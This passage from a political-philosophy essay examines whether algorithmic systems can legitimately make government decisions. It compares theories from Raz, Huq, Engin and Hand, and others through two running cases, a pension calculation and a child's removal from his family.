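Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw a stricter test from early modern Protestant political thought. The people subject to a system must authorise it through their own representative institutions. Tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies could refuse an algorithmic tool in their areas, so a tribe could reject a child-risk score that the rest of the state uses. A child's protection would then depend partly on where the family lives. Mei and Broyde accept such differences to prevent a central government from imposing its moral assumptions on everyone.

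### Results: would an accurate machine have authority?

Someone can hold power lawfully and still use it badly. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. *The Service Conception* sets out the main condition, the normal justification thesis: people must conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority guide them than if they don't. Drivers, for example, already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid more of them by obeying traffic lights than by judging every junction for themselves.

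Raz adds that an authority should base its directives on those existing reasons, and that people deciding what to do should then rely on the directive in place of those reasons. For example, a driver at a red light does not weigh the light against her own estimate of the traffic.

The main condition does not require the authority to be human. If a program calculates pensions more accurately than the clerks who pay them, the clerks will do better to follow it than their own sums. They can still reject obvious mistakes. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considers someone adding up about thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is obviously wrong, even if only by a tiny amount, while an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until someone repeats the sum. A clerk could likewise reject a record of 60 years' contributions for a woman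 of 62 and still defer to the program in ordinary cases.

Quigley argues from Raz's own concern with results that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can break when they have good reason, would probably lead to better outcomes than binding deference. This sounds sensible for the pension clerk, although such a habit can turn into automation bias.

The boy's case is harder because the machine gives a forecast rather than a directive. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr 2019) distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. A machine that estimates the boy's risk of serious harm at 15 per cent is at most a theoretical authority, and someone still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to act on.

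Let p be the probability that the boy will suffer serious harm at home, H the cost of leaving him there if he will, and R the cost of removing him if he would have been safe. If removal always prevents the harm, and has no other cost when it was needed, the service should remove him when

pH > (1 − p)R, which means p > R/(R + H)

If H is four times R, the threshold is 20 per cent and the boy stays at home. If H is nine times R, the threshold is 10 per cent and he goes into care. More data about families would improve p, but could not determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

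Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes this to mean that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and argues that the condition creates problems for Raz's theory. The condition is hard to meet for a child-risk score because once the service removes a child, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The same problem arose with cash bail in Wisconsin. The condition is easier to meet for the bus driver's pension, which she can check with a calculator.

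Another objection is that political authority does not depend only on results. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose parliament sets the rate at 1.5 per cent, and a machine correctly finds that pensioners and taxpayers would both be better off at 1.6. It still seems wrong for the machine to change the figure. Raz justified democracy by its tendency to produce good decisions, so he could answer that replacing parliament's figure would damage a system that usually serves people well. But if machines reliably governed better, Raz would have to take seriously the case for giving them authority, and a critic like Hershovitz would see that as a reason to reject the test.

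### Reasons that the public can examine

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, argue that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to make government decisions legitimate. On the theory they use, officials and judges exercise power legitimately only if their decisions serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on reasons that fit those aims and are accessible to the public. Decisions determined by machine learning fail this test because they come from opaque statistical operations.

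They call this requirement publicity, which differs from transparency. Suppose the bus driver spent two years caring for her sick mother and the pension office did not count those years, which costs her 0.015 × 2 × 30,000 = 900 euros a year. Sending her the program's code would be transparent, but she might still not understand what happened. A letter explaining that care for a parent does not count as work would give her a reason she can dispute. Seth Lazar similarly argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*.

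Human officials can be opaque too. A social worker who removes a boy from his parents may write that his bruises worried her when she really acted out of dislike for the father. But the parents can test the written reason against the medical evidence, and if it is false, the service has to find another reason or return the boy. A machine's explanation should meet the same standard. If a separate system produced the score and a language model only wrote the reasons afterwards, refuting those reasons would not change the score.

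Beckman and his co-authors do not propose to ban machine learning from government. They would ask whether it replaces decisions that used to rest on accessible reasons, and whether the institution using it still ensures that someone gives such reasons. Their theory therefore distinguishes between kinds of machines as much as between machines and people. A pension program that openly applies published rules, like the French code written in Catala, may meet the requirement of publicity better than a hurried clerk does. A risk score could prompt a visit to the boy's home, but the service would need reasons about his family before removing him.

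John Danaher worries about what happens to a whole society that cannot follow the reasons for its government's decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he adapts an old argument for rule by experts. If some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at identifying them, it may seem that those people should rule. Many democrats reply that nobody should have to obey experts whose reasons they cannot assess. Danaher thinks algorithms could take over the experts' role, and citizens may find the algorithms' reasoning even harder to follow.

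Danaher calls governance by algorithm "algocracy" and considers whether people should resist it or adapt to it. Resisting it would mean giving up benefits such as better medical or safety decisions. Adapting could mean having humans review decisions, improving people's reasoning, giving citizens technology to watch those in power, or pairing each person with an algorithm that works for them. He doubts that any of these would fully solve the problem.

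Danaher's worry is much more serious for a system that no expert can explain than for one that only experts understand. Few citizens understand the actuarial tables behind their pensions, but other actuaries do, and they can disagree in public in terms that a journalist or a member of parliament can pass on. A successful appeal would not resolve the worry, because the boy's parents might get him back while everyone else still could not say how the service chooses families.

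### Responsibility and the non-delegable core

Zeynep Engin and David Hand coined the term "non-delegable core" for functions that must remain under human authority even if a machine could perform them well. Their paper *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) bases this requirement on democratic legitimacy, not on any weakness of the technology. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of decision that belong to the core: those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

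Engin and colleagues base their argument on accountability. They argue that someone must bear responsibility for each use of public power, and that others must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person. The power must also be traceable through an unbroken chain to the people the government represents. Software can keep records and produce explanations, but it cannot bear responsibility, so if the chain ends in software, nobody is responsible. They conclude that a person must take part in making core decisions, and that reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough. Outside the core, they welcome automation and think a government can fail the public by refusing to use a system that works.

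Those who argue that a human must make core government decisions answer three objections. To the objection that people wrote the machine's rules, they reply that core decisions are those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. To the suggestion that a second AI system could check the first, they reply that this lengthens the chain of responsibility without ending it in a person. They accept that machines may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but argue that this improves the decision and still leaves no one to answer for it.

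The first reply creates a problem for the list. A fixed speeding fine seems to belong to the core because it uses coercive power, but the rule fully determines the fine. Engin and colleagues also give "a single welfare determination" as an example of a core decision. The bus driver's pension might count as one, yet an official who repeated the multiplication would delay the decision and add little else.

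The idea would work better if a decision had to meet two conditions: it needs judgement that nobody could specify in advance, and a mistake would be grave or hard to undo. Removing the boy meets both, while the speeding fine and the basic pension meet neither. The driver's two years of care are a borderline case if the law counts periods "equivalent to work", because someone has to interpret the phrase and she could lose 900 euros a year for life. An official could decide that point and leave the rest to the program.

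Engin and colleagues leave drawing the boundaries in particular fields to later research, and experience suggests that this will be difficult. Rookard's *Inherently Human Functions* proposes a similar category, modelled on the American rule barring agencies from outsourcing "inherently governmental functions", and notes that agencies have struggled with that rule for decades.

The inference that a human must take part in a decision because someone must be responsible for it also needs more support. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions that other people made, and Albania's Constitutional Court held that a public body remains responsible for what it does through a technological tool. Someone can therefore answer for a decision without having taken part in it. Engin and colleagues could reply that in a traditional ministry some civil servant did consider the case. This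 matters a great deal to the boy's parents, who can ask the social worker in court why she did not believe his grandmother, but less to the bus driver, who needs someone who can explain the formula and correct her record.

Engin and colleagues claim that "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name". As machines improve, people find it harder to second-guess them and feel more pressure to follow them. Engin and Hand call this the accountability-capability paradox. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likewise argues that judges can treat a machine's output as advice only while the gap in ability between judge and machine is modest.

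The claim is too broad. A judge who accepts a pathologist's opinion that a boy's bruises are three days old has deferred on a fact, but still has to decide whether the boy should go home. If the judge instead accepts a machine's recommendation to remove the boy, and could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one, the machine has made the decision in practice, even though the judge makes it in law. It therefore matters which question the judge defers on and whether the judge would notice a reason not to defer. A high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove that the judge has delegated the decision, as the Wisconsin trial showed.

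Engin and colleagues also apply the core to patterns that no single decision reveals. A service might have a defensible reason for every removal and still take children from poor families far more often than from rich ones with similar problems. Someone has to compare results across groups to notice this, as with the Italian teachers' postings. That person also needs the power to change the service's practice.

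### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for one: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that state action should be reasoned and individualized, and that machine decisions cause wider social harm. *The Automated State* (2024) surveys fears of such harm, including the fear that a "relentless" state will enforce its rules too perfectly and leave little room for empathy.

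Huq finds that none of the four justifies a general right. People make mistakes, hide their reasons and treat individuals as members of groups, and a well-designed machine process can sometimes do better in each of these respects. He thinks the limits on machine decisions should depend on what predictive tools can do. Within those limits, he would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

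A forecast is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the predicted risks match how often the harm occurs. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 children a 20 per cent risk of serious harm at home, about 20 of them would be seriously harmed if left there. If the child protection service removes all 100, it will take about 80 children who would have been safe. Even perfect calibration does not establish whether that is acceptable.

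Huq could answer that social workers make the same trade-off without stating it, and that different workers probably make it differently. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, similarly recommend asking whether a tool is likely to outperform the existing human process, which has its own errors and biases. That comparison is the right way to choose between two methods of estimating the boy's risk. But someone with the authority to do so must still choose the threshold, and neither a better forecast nor a right to calibration determines who has that authority.

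Huq's argument is strongest in the pension case, where the bus driver gains nothing from a right to have a person do the multiplication and may lose money if that person makes a mistake. The argument also allows for human decisions about the boy, because a predictive tool is poorly suited to a question when nobody can observe half of the answers.

### Where the theories agree

| Theory | Calculating the pension | Removing the boy |
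|---|---|---|
| Legal authorisation (Coglianese and Lehr) | A machine may decide if errors are rare | A machine may inform the decision, but automatic removal would need to survive a demanding due process test |
| Agency expertise (Calo and Citron) | A machine may decide if staff understand it and can change it | The service must keep its own judgement |
| Results (Raz) | A machine may decide if it is more accurate and people can find this out | A machine may estimate the risk, but nobody can yet know that it deserves obedience |
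| Public reasons (Beckman and co-authors) | A machine may decide if it applies public rules and the office gives reasons | The parents must receive reasons about their own family that they can dispute |
| Responsibility (Engin and colleagues) | Unclear, because their core may include every welfare decision | A person must decide and answer for it |
| Calibration (Huq) | A machine may decide | A machine may decide only if the task suits it and it respects due process |

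Every theory permits a machine to supply evidence about the boy and, apart from the doubt about how far the non-delegable core extends, to calculate the pension. No theory would permit a service to remove the boy because of a score that nobody can test, explain or challenge.

The theories agree because the two decisions differ in several ways. The pension decision has a correct answer that anyone can check, and the office can repay a mistake with interest. The boy's case depends on a forecast and a moral choice, and nobody can give him back six months with his parents. Erman (2025) also emphasises context in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, and proposes that different kinds of automated decision raise different questions of legitimacy.

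Some improvements in technology would end this agreement. Suppose many years of evidence showed that a machine protected children better than social workers did, and the machine could give parents honest reasons that they could contest. Raz and Huq would then have little ground for keeping it from deciding. Coglianese and Lehr would want Congress to authorise it and courts to find its errors acceptable. Beckman and his co-authors could accept it if its reasons served the legislature's aims. Engin and colleagues would still object, because the parents would have nobody to hold responsible for the decision to take their son.

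### Does public acceptance settle the matter?

In experiments, people's willingness to accept automated decisions depends on the decision and on what humans still do. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about three ways of making European Union policy: by politicians alone (the existing arrangement), by AI alone, or by both together. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when they worked without it, but thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say.

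Araujo and colleagues (2020) found a result more favourable to AI in the Netherlands, where 958 people judged decisions in the media, health and justice. Many worried about automation in general, yet they often rated specific AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people thought human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. Participants preferred human judges more because of beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than because of a feeling that only a person could listen to them.

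These participants judged imaginary cases before today's models existed. If the preference for human judges depends mainly on expected accuracy, it may well have weakened since. People who expect to lose a child or a pension might also answer differently from people filling in a questionnaire.

Even a perfect survey would measure whether people accept a decision-maker's authority, not whether it has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that theorists often confuse the two. Many Australians paid debts raised under Robodebt because they assumed the government was entitled to the money, but their acceptance did not make the debts lawful. A majority may approve of a system that its members never expect to face. Conversely, parents who have seriously hurt their son may never accept his removal, however fair the process was.

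Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a different, sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief, and Abiri gives good reasons to care about it. People cooperate more readily with authorities they see as legitimate, and performing well does not guarantee that an authority will be seen that way. Social media companies, for example, gave billions of people a way to publish, and then faced a revolt against their power to decide who could speak.

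Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises should make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms and give people a real chance to contest the results. Each measure would help to justify the government's power as well as win public acceptance of it. But a government could win acceptance without any of them, through good advertising or a friendly avatar. If 90 per cent of the public approved of automated child removal, the government would know how much resistance to expect, but the parents of a removed child would still be entitled to ask who had made the decision and why.
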